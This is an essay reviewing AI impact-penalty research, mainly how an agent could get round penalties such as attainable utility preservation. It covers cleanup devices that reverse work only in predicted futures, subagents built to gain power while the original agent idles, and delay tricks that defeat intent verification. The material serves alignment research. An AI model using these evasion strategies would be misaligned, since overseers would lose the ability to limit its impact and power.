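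With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed the sushi, vase and box tests in every version. Krakovna and colleagues did not run the off-switch test with this baseline, because their method of computing rollouts assumed a world without chance events. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which no agent has outside a toy world. The stepwise baseline goes wrong when an agent has to clean up after itself, which none of the four worlds requires.

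### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the door to leave the house and go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent ought to close the door after leaving.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. When the agent opens the door, it predicts that the vase will break if it then does nothing. The penalty for opening the door therefore includes the broken vase, even if the agent plans to close the door a moment later. Once the door is open, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but a measure that penalises all changes would penalise the agent again for saving it.

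Krakovna's 2020 LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, published under the name Vika, describes an agent that accelerates a car towards its destination. By default, the car then keeps a constant speed, which will take it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is part of the default outcome, so braking counts as a deviation from it.

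If an agent is compared with a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to close the door and to brake, because in that world the vase is whole and the pedestrian is alive. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the beginning of the episode. But this is the inaction baseline again, and under it the agent puts the saved vase back on the belt.

### Running totals and final differences

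Turner chose to give agents no credit for later repairs. He proved in a 2018 lemma that no further action can lower the total penalty, because each action adds a sum of absolute values to it, which can't be negative.

Suppose an attainable utility is 0.9, one action lowers it to 0.6 and a second action raises it back to 0.9, and doing nothing would leave it unchanged at each point. With only this utility in the penalty set, the agent incurs two penalties of 0.3, for a total of 0.6, although the net change is zero. In general, for values $v_0$, $v_1$ and $v_2$,

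$$|v_0 - v_1| + |v_1 - v_2| \;\ge\; |v_0 - v_2|$$

The total keeps growing even when the agent puts things back, just as the distance a person has walked keeps growing on the way home. This also means that an agent can't reduce its penalty by splitting an action into smaller steps.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, instead proposed a penalty that resembles the person's distance from home. Their distance-impact penalties use a measure of the distance between states, and they proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. An agent that has fully restored the world by the end therefore has no penalty left. A simple way to get this property is to charge the agent whenever the distance $d_t$ from the reference state grows and to refund it whenever the distance shrinks. With no discounting, the intermediate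 terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (d_{t+1} - d_t) = d_T - d_0$$

The agent can't gain by repeatedly making and clearing up the same mess, because the penalty and reward in each round add up to zero. Griffin and colleagues found in grid worlds that their penalties could prevent side effects while still letting the agent complete its task. The penalties also work with algorithms that learn without a model of the world, whereas rollouts require one. However, the agent incurs no net penalty for temporary harm. If a robot felled an oak and had a suitable replacement standing at the end, it would not be penalized for the ten summers without shade.

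The table below compares the vase and the door under both kinds of rule. A vase that ends up whole instead of broken, or the reverse, counts as a change of 1, and nothing else counts. The running total uses stepwise comparisons with rollouts and penalises all changes. The final difference compares the end of the episode with what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

| What the agent does | Running total | Final difference |
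|---|---|---|
| Saves the vase and leaves it off the belt | 1 | 1 |
| Saves the vase and puts it back | 2 | 0 |
| Opens the door and leaves it open | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the door and closes it | 2 | 0 |

The numbers for the vase and the door are identical. A running total discourages the agent from putting the vase back and from closing the door, while a final difference encourages both. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, because saving the vase is the purpose of the first task, while opening the door is only a means to the second. Neither rule includes whether a change is the purpose of a task or a means to it.

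Krakovna, again writing as Vika, suggested using the task reward to keep the agent from breaking the vase after rescuing it. Designers can't list everything an agent should avoid, but they already have to specify what it should achieve. Instead of giving the agent 50 points once, they could give it 2.5 points for each of 20 steps on which the vase is whole. The agent would then lose 2.5 points per step by letting the vase break to avoid a penalty of 1, so it leaves the vase alone. If the agent gets its reward only once, designers can restart the baseline when it does. After the rescue, the new baseline has the vase off the belt, so breaking it counts as a deviation. The agent that goes to the store gets its reward only when it arrives, so until then its baseline still starts in the house with the door closed.

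This works well for the vase but less well for the cancer cure. An AI rewarded for every day on which nobody has cancer could keep earning the reward while killing people in other ways. The designers would have to specify that people should also live longer, along with every other benefit they hoped for, so a list of things to preserve would partly replace the list of things to avoid.

Armstrong objected to the pedestrian example on similar grounds. Driving on might kill a pedestrian or make a pigeon fly off the road, and he thought the agent needed some idea of which outcome matters. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should determine how strong that reason is. It would be stronger for the pedestrian, because a death removes more options than a pigeon's flight. Turner thought this approach could achieve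 a lot but would eventually need information about what people value, because breaking a vase on the other side of the planet, for example, would hardly change the agent's own options.

### Offsetting arranged beforehand

Turner's lemma covers only ex post offsetting, in which the agent takes a further action to reduce the impact of an earlier one. Turner distinguished this from ex ante offsetting, which the agent arranges beforehand. For example, the agent might build a machine that takes the vase off the belt at the press of a button and later puts it back. The agent presses the button, collects its reward and does nothing more, so there is no later action for the lemma to rule out. The predicted result of pressing the button already includes the machine putting the vase back, so the vase is broken at the end of the rollout whether or not the agent pressed the button. The cleanup device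 that ofer described is ex ante offsetting on a much larger scale.

Turner saw that allowing this freely would bring back most of the harm of offsetting after the fact, but a complete ban seemed too strict. A self-driving car constantly corrects its own earlier movements, and an agent penalized separately for each movement could hardly build one. He wasn't sure where the boundary lay, or even whether the fatal cancer cure counted as offsetting, since the cure and the death come from a single action.

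Turner's tentative solution was an extra rule: an action incurs the prohibitive penalty of 1.01 unless it brings the agent's own task closer than doing nothing would. The agent would not put the vase back, because that does not help to save it, but it would switch on the car, because that helps to get the passenger to work. Turner hoped that the rule would remove most of the strange ways around his penalty, but he had no proof. One drawback is that the rule, as stated, would also forbid closing the door, because that does not help the agent get to the store.

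### Whether a safe agent should ever offset

Turner had listed the absence of offsetting among the properties an impact measure should have. One reader of his 2018 post doubted that this was desirable, and asked him to consider an agent that has to start an intelligent species on a single new planet. If the agent creates the species and then does nothing, the species will spread to many other planets. If the agent gives it a stern talk soon after, the species will stay where it is. The whole plan has a modest impact, but under Turner's rule the penalty for creating the species includes its spread to all the planets it would have reached without the talk.

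Turner asked why the agent couldn't design a species that would not spread. The reader replied that this might not be possible, for instance if the colonists had to be more or less human, and that a good measure should work even in worlds where it is impossible. Turner then said that nobody should create such a species without a great deal of thought. The reader offered a less fraught example, a powerful AI system that is safe as long as somebody supervises it, which is not very burdensome to do.

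Turner's main argument was that people may want to switch an agent off at any moment, and that doing so is dangerous if the agent's plan has a low impact only once it is complete. He compared such plans to juggling bombs, which is harmless only while a good juggler keeps going. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for each action depends on what would happen if the agent stopped right after taking it. The penalty for opening the door therefore includes the broken vase, because an agent switched off in the doorway would leave the vase to break.

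He also asked how a measure that permits offsetting could determine what to offset without a value judgement, especially for effects that began before anyone switched the agent on. He thought an impact measure didn't need to allow every reasonable plan, as long as it allowed some low-impact way of reaching each goal. Designers could raise the budget slowly until the agent found one. The reader found this convincing only insofar as Turner's measure captured what people mean by impact.

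The argument from interruption works well for plans the agent has not yet started, but much less well for mistakes. Suppose an agent has nearly finished a nuclear power plant and only then learns that the plant will release dangerous radiation unless it adds safety features. Under the stepwise baseline, the release is now the default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. If the measure penalises gains as well as losses, the penalty for preventing it may even exceed the agent's budget. Turner's answer was to keep agents with poor models of the world away from situations where they could do great harm. But even a good model can make a mistake over a long run, and hardware can fail, so the reader's worry about a rule that works only if nothing ever goes wrong was reasonable.

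The reader raised a related problem involving natural disasters. Since Turner's penalty treats gains and losses alike, an agent with a small budget could not stop a disaster that was about to wipe out humanity. It could not even warn people if it expected the warning to save them. Turner accepted this and thought such an agent should serve as a technical adviser, helping people design a different system for work on that scale. The reader had hoped to use impact penalties much more widely, for any goal that might lead to extreme behaviour if the agent pursued it too hard.

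Turner often answered objections of this kind by having the agent build a machine that needs only one action to start it, like the self-driving car. The reader noticed that, more generally, the agent might do best by creating a successor to carry out a plan with a small overall impact, corrections included, and then doing nothing itself. The ban on offsetting would then apply to the original agent while the successor did the offsetting, and the successor would be harder for people to interrupt.

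## The argument for a cleanup device

ofer proposed the cleanup device, in a comment under Turner's 2018 post, as a way around the long-term penalty. The argument has five steps:

1. To find the long-term penalty for an action, the agent compares two predicted futures. In one, it takes the action and then does nothing until the end of the epoch. In the other, it does nothing from that step on.
2. The agent can build a device that watches it and detects when it has started doing nothing for the rest of the epoch.
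3. When the device detects this, it reverses everything the agent has done since finishing the device.
4. The agent's model of the world includes the device, so both predicted futures include the cleanup.
5. The two futures therefore end up alike except for the residue, which is whatever the cleanup fails to restore, including the resources it used. Once the device exists, the long-term penalty covers only the residue.

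ofer expected some residue, because some environments cannot be put back and some utility functions keep a low score even after a perfect restoration.

The cleanup device never has to run, because the penalty depends on what would happen if the agent stopped, and the agent can keep working. For example, a robot might have to build a warehouse on a meadow. Its penalty set contains one goal, growing hay there, and doing nothing leaves the attainable utility of that goal unchanged. The invented numbers below show how much hay the robot could still grow at the end of the epoch if it stopped after each step, and the resulting long-term penalty.

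| Step | Attainable utility without the device | Penalty | Attainable utility with the device | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 1. Builds the device, or does nothing | 0.90 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 2. Strips the turf | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 3. Pours the concrete | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 4. Puts up the warehouse | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.60 | | 0.06 |

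The device cuts the total penalty by nine tenths, although the same warehouse stands on the same meadow with or without it. Afterwards the robot only has to keep doing something, such as sweeping the warehouse floor, because the device would pull the warehouse down if the robot did nothing for the rest of the epoch.

The robot would also be penalised for dismantling the device. If it did so after step 4 and then stopped, the warehouse would stay, and the penalty for dismantling would be 0.84 − 0.30 = 0.54, exactly as much as the device had saved. The device works less well the later in the epoch the robot builds, because the cleanup has to finish before the agent's attainable utilities are compared at the end. In a hundred-year epoch, building in the second year leaves 98 years for the cleanup, but building in the last year leaves only months.

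The device can lower the penalty even if it wouldn't work, because Turner's penalty depends on the robot's own predictions. A robot that wrongly predicts a thorough cleanup gets the same low penalty as one that predicts it correctly. Since the device never runs, the robot may never discover the mistake.

The immediate penalty is a separate hurdle, because it measures what the agent could achieve right after each action, before any cleanup.

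### Whether the agent could build it

Turner's best-known reply, that cleanup itself has an impact and uses energy, is about how much impact would remain afterward. His other objections were about whether the agent could get a cleanup device without a large penalty.

A machine that can reverse the work of a powerful agent must be powerful too. The meadow device would need diggers, lorries and a supply of turf, which the robot could also use for many other goals. Finishing the device should therefore raise many attainable utilities, which the penalty discourages. To avoid this, ofer suggested that the device could destroy itself if the agent tried to use it for anything else, even during construction. The device would then add nothing to what the agent could achieve, so the penalty for gains would disappear.

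Turner thought this made no sense, because the agent would have to program in the full list of permitted uses before finishing the device. ofer did not claim to know how to do it, but thought the agent might find it as easy as copying itself and giving the copy a different utility function. The agent would have to do this carefully enough to avoid a large impact at any one step.

Turner also asked how an agent that had not yet seized power could make something so powerful. In their scenario, the agent needed 100 steps to seize control. ofer asked what would stop it from building the device first, apart from human operators noticing something suspicious. He again pointed out that a program may only need to run a modified copy of itself. Turner dropped the point because one could just as well suppose the agent was already powerful.

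The copy is a good answer for an agent that works on computers, where the same commands that make a change can often reverse it. It is less convincing for the meadow, because a copy of the robot's software would contain the knowledge needed to re-lay turf but would not have a digger. If the copy had to acquire one, the agent would need to arrange this without gaining power itself or making its other goals harder to achieve.

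Turner's remaining objection was that building the device would probably set back nearly every goal by one step. ofer replied that useful work also does this, because in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle Turner had used as a test, almost every move takes the agent a step closer to some goals and a step further from others. Turner answered that the ImpactUnit accounts for this. A single move is the natural unit of impact in the puzzle, but in a world where the unit is one paperclip, setting back every plan by a whole step would incur a large penalty. ofer then asked why moving a robot's arm one centimetre to build the device should waste more than moving it one centimetre to make a paperclip.

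ofer had the better of this exchange. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, which also takes up a step, so the time spent on building adds nothing. Only the materials do, along with any change in where the agent ends up.

### Intent verification

Turner relied most on intent verification, his name for the extra rule against actions that do not help with the agent's own task. With $u_A$ again for the task's utility function, an action $a$ passes only if

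$$Q_{u_A}(ha) > Q_{u_A}(h\varnothing)$$

The agent must be able to do better at its task after the action than after doing nothing for one step. It makes this comparison by looking ahead to the end of the epoch and ignoring the impact penalty.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* introduced the rule because readers kept finding ways around the penalty. One was to build a device that detects which utility function the agent is pursuing and shows it whatever observations keep the attainable utilities constant. Another was to delay an effect until after the epoch. Turner noticed that each trick seemed to include at least one step that an agent without a penalty would never take. A robot whose only goal was a warehouse would have no use for a machine that might pull it down, so building the cleanup device would fail the test.

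ofer agreed that the rule would block the device, but argued that it would block most useful work too. Suppose the best way to make paperclips over a hundred years is to seize control of the world's steel first. At step 11, the agent could start on a single paperclip that takes five actions to make. The first action might be to pick up some wire. But the test asks how well the agent could do afterwards if it pursued paperclips without any penalty, and it would do best to drop the wire and go after the steel. Picking up the wire therefore gains it nothing over waiting, and the action fails. Only the fifth action, which completes a paperclip on the spot, might pass. The agent can never get that far, because the rule has already forbidden the first four. Meanwhile, every action that brings it closer to controlling the steel passes.

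Turner replied that a filter with too many false alarms was still a great advance, because stopping the harmful behaviour had seemed the harder part and designers would now only have to relax the filter. ofer compared Turner's filter to one that allows an action whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is greater than some threshold. Setting the threshold to 1 stops all harmful behaviour, and lowering it makes the filter more lenient, but no setting makes the filter useful. Turner took this as a caricature of his rule. ofer apologised and said the example was only meant to show which part of the argument was unclear.

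Turner also suggested that the agent could follow the best plan for its task until the impact became too high, and perhaps keep repeating the plan's harmless first steps. But ofer objected that if the best plan starts with an unsafe grab for resources, there are no harmless first steps to repeat. Turner thought there might be some, but called this speculation.

The rule also works best when actions are very small. Turner acknowledged that if one action can be as large as "go to the store and buy food", an agent could hide a precaution against the penalty inside an action that also helps with the task. For example, the warehouse robot could switch on an assistant that lays bricks and would also restore the meadow if the robot stopped. This would pass the test because the bricks help. With smaller actions, the rule could catch the step in which the robot adds the instruction to restore the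 meadow. But smaller actions also strengthen ofer's objection, since fewer of them complete anything useful.

Another commenter agreed with ofer on the main point. An impact measure that one knows nothing about might forbid all harmful behaviour, and the whole difficulty might be making it lenient enough. People did know something about Turner's measure, but it was not obvious to this commenter that anyone could relax it enough to allow useful work without also allowing harm. Turner held that the agent could apparently do every task in at least one way.

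The exchange ended without agreement. ofer promised to think further and suggested continuing elsewhere. By then ofer was claiming only that the agent might avoid "some unknown fraction" of the long-term penalty, and that intent verification could not be relied on to prevent this. Both claims seem right. The rule does block the device, but nobody in the discussion showed how to relax it enough to let an agent make a paperclip.

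### Armstrong's robot and the teleporters

The cleanup device is a kind of subagent, an agent that another agent creates and that acts on its own. In 2018, Turner argued that an agent would incur about the same penalty for creating a high-impact successor as for having a high impact itself. A reader of TurnTrout's post already doubted this, and imagined an agent that builds a powerful helper to pursue the agent's real goal. The agent would never ask the helper to switch to another goal, but because the helper would switch if asked, the agent would still be able to achieve that other goal.

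Armstrong developed this idea in a series of posts in 2020. The series' *Appendix* describes a robot at one end of a very long corridor with a blue button at the other end. The robot gets its reward when it reaches the button. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and if the robot enters one, it can teleport anywhere from then on. In this small world, that amounts to becoming very powerful.

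To prevent this, the designers use a penalty set with a single goal, standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The closer the robot is to a teleporter, the sooner it could reach the button, and the higher its attainable utility. Suppose reaching the button is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. When the robot is two moves from a teleporter, its attainable utility is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, because it needs a third turn to teleport. When it is one move away, its attainable utility is 8.1. Moving one step closer therefore incurs a penalty of 0.81, and moving one step further away is also penalized. If the penalty's weight is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and never becomes powerful.

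If some spare parts are placed beside the robot, it can assemble them into a second robot without moving, so it stays two moves from a teleporter throughout. Its quickest way to reach the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so its attainable utility does not change and it incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is working, the first does nothing for ever. The second robot walks into the alcove, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button. If the reward requires the first robot to be there in person, the second can disable it and carry it there. This plan is worthwhile as long as building the second robot takes at least a few turns less than walking.

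The loophole comes from the stepwise baseline, which swaps the agent's last action for the null action. If that action already was the null action, and chance plays no part, the current state and the baseline state are the same:

$$a_{t-1} = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(s_t; s'_t) = 0$$

The penalty is therefore zero whatever the subagent does. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner and colleagues had listed the baseline's zero penalty for inaction as an advantage. Armstrong showed in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this property undermines every deviation measure, including one that tracks billions of separate quantities.

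Only the penalties for building the subagent remain, and the agent can avoid these by programming it carefully. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's robot programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then whatever it likes. Switching the subagent on doesn't change the robot's attainable utility, because the robot could still walk to the red button before the subagent got in the way. More generally, if the agent ever pursued the goal in the penalty set, the subagent could help or hinder it just enough to keep its attainable utility constant. The agent never pursues that goal, so the subagent is free to do something else.

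Armstrong's robot builds the subagent without legs, programs it, and attaches the legs last, so the subagent can do very little until it is finished. This partly answers Turner's doubt about a device that enforces its own restrictions before it is complete. The robot also has to make the program hard to change, because otherwise the robot could gain power by reprogramming a nearly finished subagent.

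### What happens when the agent waits

The version of the penalty in this example measures effects only one step ahead, and a commenter on Armstrong's posts saw little point in studying it. Without inaction rollouts, a stepwise baseline misses every delayed effect, whether or not there is a subagent. With rollouts, the agent predicts what will happen if it creates the subagent and then does nothing, so the penalty for creating the subagent can include the effects of the subagent's later actions.

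Armstrong first argued that a subagent could get around this as well. In *(In)action rollouts* he considered penalties that predict what would happen if the agent followed some fixed policy for a while and then pursued a goal from the penalty set. The agent would send the subagent a small signal that the agent was not following that policy. The subagent would then be almost completely free, because nearly all its restrictions would apply only in the imagined case where the agent did follow it. The commenter doubted that a subagent could keep every attainable utility at its baseline value after every possible wait unless it did nothing.

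Armstrong limited the claim in the illustrated summary. If the fixed policy is to do nothing, the agent also does nothing in reality after creating the subagent. The subagent then cannot tell the imagined case from the real one, so it has to keep to its restrictions in both. The stepwise baseline therefore works like an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent.

ofer's device escapes this limit because it divides the work the other way round. Armstrong's subagent acts while the agent waits, so the wait in the rollout really happens. ofer's agent does the work itself while the device waits, so the rollout describes a future that never arrives. The device can therefore promise to restore everything without ever doing so. In return, the agent remains exposed to the immediate penalty for every action, which Armstrong's idle robot avoids.

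### Having the power and using it

The inaction baseline does not remove the problem either. In the illustrated summary, the robot starts eight moves from a red button and is penalized for any increase in its ability to reach that button. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot would have to take a winding route of 28 turns to avoid the penalty. A subagent could go through the short corridor in nine turns. The robot gains by building one if this takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

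The subagent can pass beside the red button because the penalty depends on what the first robot could do, and that robot is eight moves away. This works only if the first robot gives up control of the subagent. If it could shout "go south" and the subagent obeyed, it could get the red button pressed in a single turn, and its attainable utility would rise sharply.

If designers wanted the penalty to cover the subagent's abilities too, they would need a general way to recognise subagents and determine what each could do. Armstrong compared the subagent to a boulder rolling past the button. The boulder can't turn south because of its momentum, and the subagent can't because of its program. It is hard to state a rule that counts the subagent's failure to turn as a missed opportunity but the boulder's as mere physics.

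The penalty still limits the subagent somewhat. If the subagent were going to step on the red button, the first robot could satisfy the goal by waiting, so the first robot's attainable utility would rise. The penalty therefore restricts the subagent from using a power, but no longer from gaining it. In one variation, the goal in the penalty set is met only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then walk across the button, pausing for one extra turn to cancel the effect. The first robot cannot do this without a penalty, because its attainable utility rises as it approaches the button, whatever it plans to do there.

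Penalties on losses are harder to get around. If the robot has to give its own legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button itself, and it incurs a penalty unless the subagent would go there on its orders. To avoid the penalty, the robot must keep control of the subagent. Two papers reached a similar conclusion from another direction. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a car-making agent can build a second assembly line run by a subagent that either obeys a stop signal or cannot receive one. One design of the agent is indifferent to building the unstoppable kind, while a modified design avoids it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that penalties for losing flexibility will lead an agent to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect, at least where resources are limited and the future is uncertain.

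Armstrong's results for the two baselines, leaving out rollouts, come to this:

| What the penalty covers | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's abilities | A subagent gets around it | A subagent gets around it |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | A subagent gets around it | The penalty still works |
| Changes in many measured quantities | A subagent gets around it | The penalty still works |

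Turner's measure counts both gains and losses, so under the inaction baseline a subagent has to keep the agent's abilities from rising or falling. Armstrong thought an intelligent agent could often arrange this, much as a person can keep little cash in their pocket while carrying a bank card. This is plausible, but he demonstrated it only in small worlds with a single goal in the penalty set. With many goals, the subagent would have to keep the agent's ability to achieve each one steady at the same time. However, it would only need to bring the penalty below that of doing the task some other way, not to zero.

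An agent can also get around the penalty without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions. If the robot could prevent itself from turning while it walked, it could go straight down the short corridor past the red button, because it would be unable to turn towards the button. Armstrong's most extreme case is an agent shut in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent has promised to obey certain orders, which the agent will never give, and is otherwise the same agent with fewer restrictions.

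### Replies and attempted repairs

The commenter who had defended rollouts thought designers could limit the problem by choosing better goals for the penalty set. They could include a goal that every state satisfies except the one before the agent creates a subagent. If the agent did nothing, the world would stay in that state, but a working subagent would soon change it, so creating one would incur a penalty. Armstrong objected that this requires a way to identify subagents, and the commenter answered that it only requires a way to identify the starting state.

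Armstrong's stronger point was that showing a penalty exists isn't enough, because an agent could still prefer to create a subagent if doing so incurs a smaller penalty than any other useful plan. A subagent with fine control over the world may be able to keep the penalty that small. The commenter agreed that this comparison matters, and gave a reason why creating a subagent might incur the smaller penalty. A stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises a driver repeatedly on a winding road, because letting go of the wheel at any bend would cause a crash. An agent that hands the driving to a subagent incurs only one penalty, for the whole journey.

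Commenting on the teleporter example, Turner conceded that an agent can make the formal measurement of its power stop tracking its real power, and he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. He tried to fix it by using the agent's own reward function as the only goal in the penalty set. A subagent that limited the agent's measured ability would then also limit the agent's ability to do its own task, so the agent would seem to have no reason to build one.

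Armstrong found a gap in this version too. Suppose the agent needs $N$ turns to build a subagent. It programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, and to start work at once if the subagent is finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing then lead to the same expected reward at each turn, so neither incurs a penalty. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

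Turner credited the problem to ofer, whose first device in 2018 had relied on the same kind of delay. An agent that can seize control in 100 steps builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses at some point. The agent gains control after 101 steps whether it pauses now or works straight through and is then delayed, so continuing looks no different from waiting. Turner had called this clever and suggested making the device cause the delay only 99 per cent of the time. Each step then helps the agent slightly, as intent verification requires, but the whole plan incurs a penalty equal to about two steps instead of 100.

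The problem had persisted through several changes to the formula. Turner took this as some evidence that it was harder than the others, though not strong evidence, since people had often declared his approach doomed over faults he later fixed. Krakovna thought the repair gave up too much. Suppose an AI is rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. Penalizing its ability to do that task would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, but not from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because the pandemic would not help it design more viruses. Turner accepted that his equations did not work as well as he had hoped, but still thought there might be a better way to express the idea.

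By his 2021 AXRP interview, Turner had become less hopeful that limiting impact would lead to safe AGI, for reasons that had little to do with subagents. Even if designers could set an exact limit on impact, he expected competing companies to keep raising it until one of them went too far. Naiff and Goel revisited Armstrong's result in 2023 and accepted it. They concluded that a subagent can get around limits on an agent's gains in ability but not limits on its losses, and that the remaining limits are too loose to keep the agent from gaining power.

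## Why cleanup is further impact, and what it costs in energy

Turner first replied that cleanup by the device seems to be "just further impact" in most cases. He wrote that nobody could simply assume a robot that turns back time without using energy. ofer asked what would prevent the device from using that energy, since the cleanup happens only in the futures the agent predicts when calculating its long-term penalty. Turner answered that nothing would, but that using energy changes which resources are available. He added that if he made a paperclip, destroying it afterward would add to the impact.

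Cleanup is further impact because *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines impact as a change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Making one paperclip has a low impact because the agent can still do many other things with its remaining energy. Turning the planet into paperclips has a high impact, partly because it would take a long time to undo and partly because nobody would ever get back the free energy (energy that can still do work). Melting a paperclip down recovers the steel but uses more energy, which leaves less for every other goal.

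### An energy account

The numbers here are invented, since neither Turner nor ofer gave figures. Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy, an action uses 10, and undoing it uses 12. The agent has 100 units left if it does nothing, 90 if it acts, and 78 if it acts and then undoes the action. Measured by energy alone, the cleanup more than doubles the impact, from 10 to 22.

With a cleanup device, the long-term penalty compares 78 with an untouched 100 only at the agent's first action. After that, both of the futures it compares include the cleanup. The table leaves out the resources needed to build the device.

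| Actions already taken | Energy left if the agent acts once more and stops | Energy left if it stops now | Difference | Energy actually left if it acts and keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 100 | 22 | 90 |
| 1 | 56 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| 2 | 34 | 56 | 22 | 70 |

The energy needed to undo the earlier actions is the same in both futures, so it cancels. This leaves the energy for one more action and for undoing it. If each attainable utility equals the share of energy left, the penalty is 0.22 per action. After three actions the total penalty is 0.66. The agent has used only 30 units of energy by then, because the device has never run.

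The agent would incur the same 0.22 penalty if it made a paperclip (0.10) and then destroyed it itself (0.12), but it would have no paperclip left. With the device, it incurs that penalty and keeps the paperclip.

The device therefore converts other kinds of impact into resource use. Whether this lowers the penalty depends on how much other impact there was. The next table covers a single goal, again with 10 units for the action and 12 for the cleanup.

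| Action | Change in attainable utility without the device | Change with the device |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a paperclip | −0.10 for energy, −0.01 for the rest: −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Strips a meadow | −0.10 for energy, −0.40 for the rest: −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Builds a useful machine | −0.10 for energy, +0.30 for the rest: +0.20 | −0.22 |

The device doubles the penalty for the paperclip, more than halves it for the meadow, and raises it slightly for the machine. Without the device, the energy the agent uses partly cancels what it gains. With the device, the gain disappears, leaving the energy used for both the action and the cleanup. If the cleanup used only 2 units, the penalty would fall from 0.20 to 0.12, though the immediate penalty would still include the gain.

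For losses, and assuming a cleanup that restores everything except the energy, the device lowers the total long-term penalty when

$$b + nc < nw$$

where $b$ is the penalty for building it, $n$ is the number of actions it covers, $c$ is the cleanup energy per action and $w$ is the other damage per action, all measured as changes in attainable utility. Turner's paperclip is the example that suits his argument best, because $w$ is almost zero. A paperclip changes very little apart from the resources that went into it.

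The size of the penalty set also supports Turner's argument. Energy is useful for a great many goals, while a ruined meadow affects only some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 goals of equal weight, each with an attainable utility of 0.9 that is proportional to the agent's energy. An action that ruins one goal and changes nothing else incurs a penalty of 0.9/1,000, or 0.0009. A cleanup that uses 0.1 per cent of the agent's energy lowers each attainable utility by 0.0009, so the average penalty is the same. The cleanup is worthwhile only if it uses less than a thousandth of the agent's energy. This fits Turner's theory that his penalty works because power is a common currency for achieving goals. However, some goals, such as standing on a particular square, hardly depend on energy, and for those the cleanup adds almost no penalty.

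Even when cleanup takes a lot of energy, it limits how many actions the agent can take more than it limits the kinds of action. With 110 units of energy, the agent could take eleven actions without the device or five with it. Each of those five could do any amount of damage, as long as the device could reverse it using 12 units.

### Saving energy that people would waste

ofer had a further answer. The device could make up for the energy it used by saving energy or other resources that humanity would otherwise waste before the end of the epoch. Turner had already allowed that there might be a way to do the cleanup with "available energy", and ofer wondered whether this was what he meant. Turner thought it made no difference, because intent verification would rule the device out anyway, and his next reply did not return to the point.

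Suppose that after undoing one action, the device saves 22 units of energy by switching off the heating in empty offices, which brings the total back to 100. This is a further intervention, because the device has to take control of other people's thermostats and leaves the offices cold. It is also offsetting, because the 22 units that the agent and the device used are still gone, and the device has only kept a different 22 from being used.

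The device also has to save the right amount. If the offices waste 50 units and the device saves all of them in both futures, the futures end with 128 and 150 units, which still differ by 22. Building the device would also raise the agent's prospects from 100 units to 150, and the penalty covers gains as well as losses. Researchers still use attainable utility preservation this way, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). To lower the penalty, the device has to bring the total to exactly 100 units in both futures. It must save 22 units if the agent has acted once and none if the agent has not acted, and let people waste the rest.

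A clever agent might manage this, but a robot with a solar panel can do it without being clever. Suppose the robot's battery holds 100 units. An action drains it to 90, but the panel refills it within a few days, and any further sunlight goes unused. By the end of the epoch, the battery is full whether or not the robot took the action. The panel can also power the cleanup if there is enough time left to recharge the battery afterwards. The robot uses nobody else's energy, and the long-term penalty for energy is zero, although the immediate penalty still includes the missing 10 units.

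So ofer's rejoinder holds for energy that arrives steadily and that the agent can store only in limited amounts. It is much weaker for a fixed stock such as oil, because any saving has to cut into something people were doing.

### Landauer's limit

The 12 units for the cleanup were invented, and a better machine might need fewer. But physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which cleanup often involves. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that an operation which discards information must release heat. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives a general form of this limit, in which taking a system from $n$ equally likely states to $m$ equally likely states releases at least $kT\ln(n/m)$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature.

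The reason is that the known laws of physics never merge two states of the universe into one. If a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1 and the computer sets it to 0 regardless, two possible states of the cell become one. The difference has to go somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings, which is heat. For one bit at 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is

$$kT\ln 2 = 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

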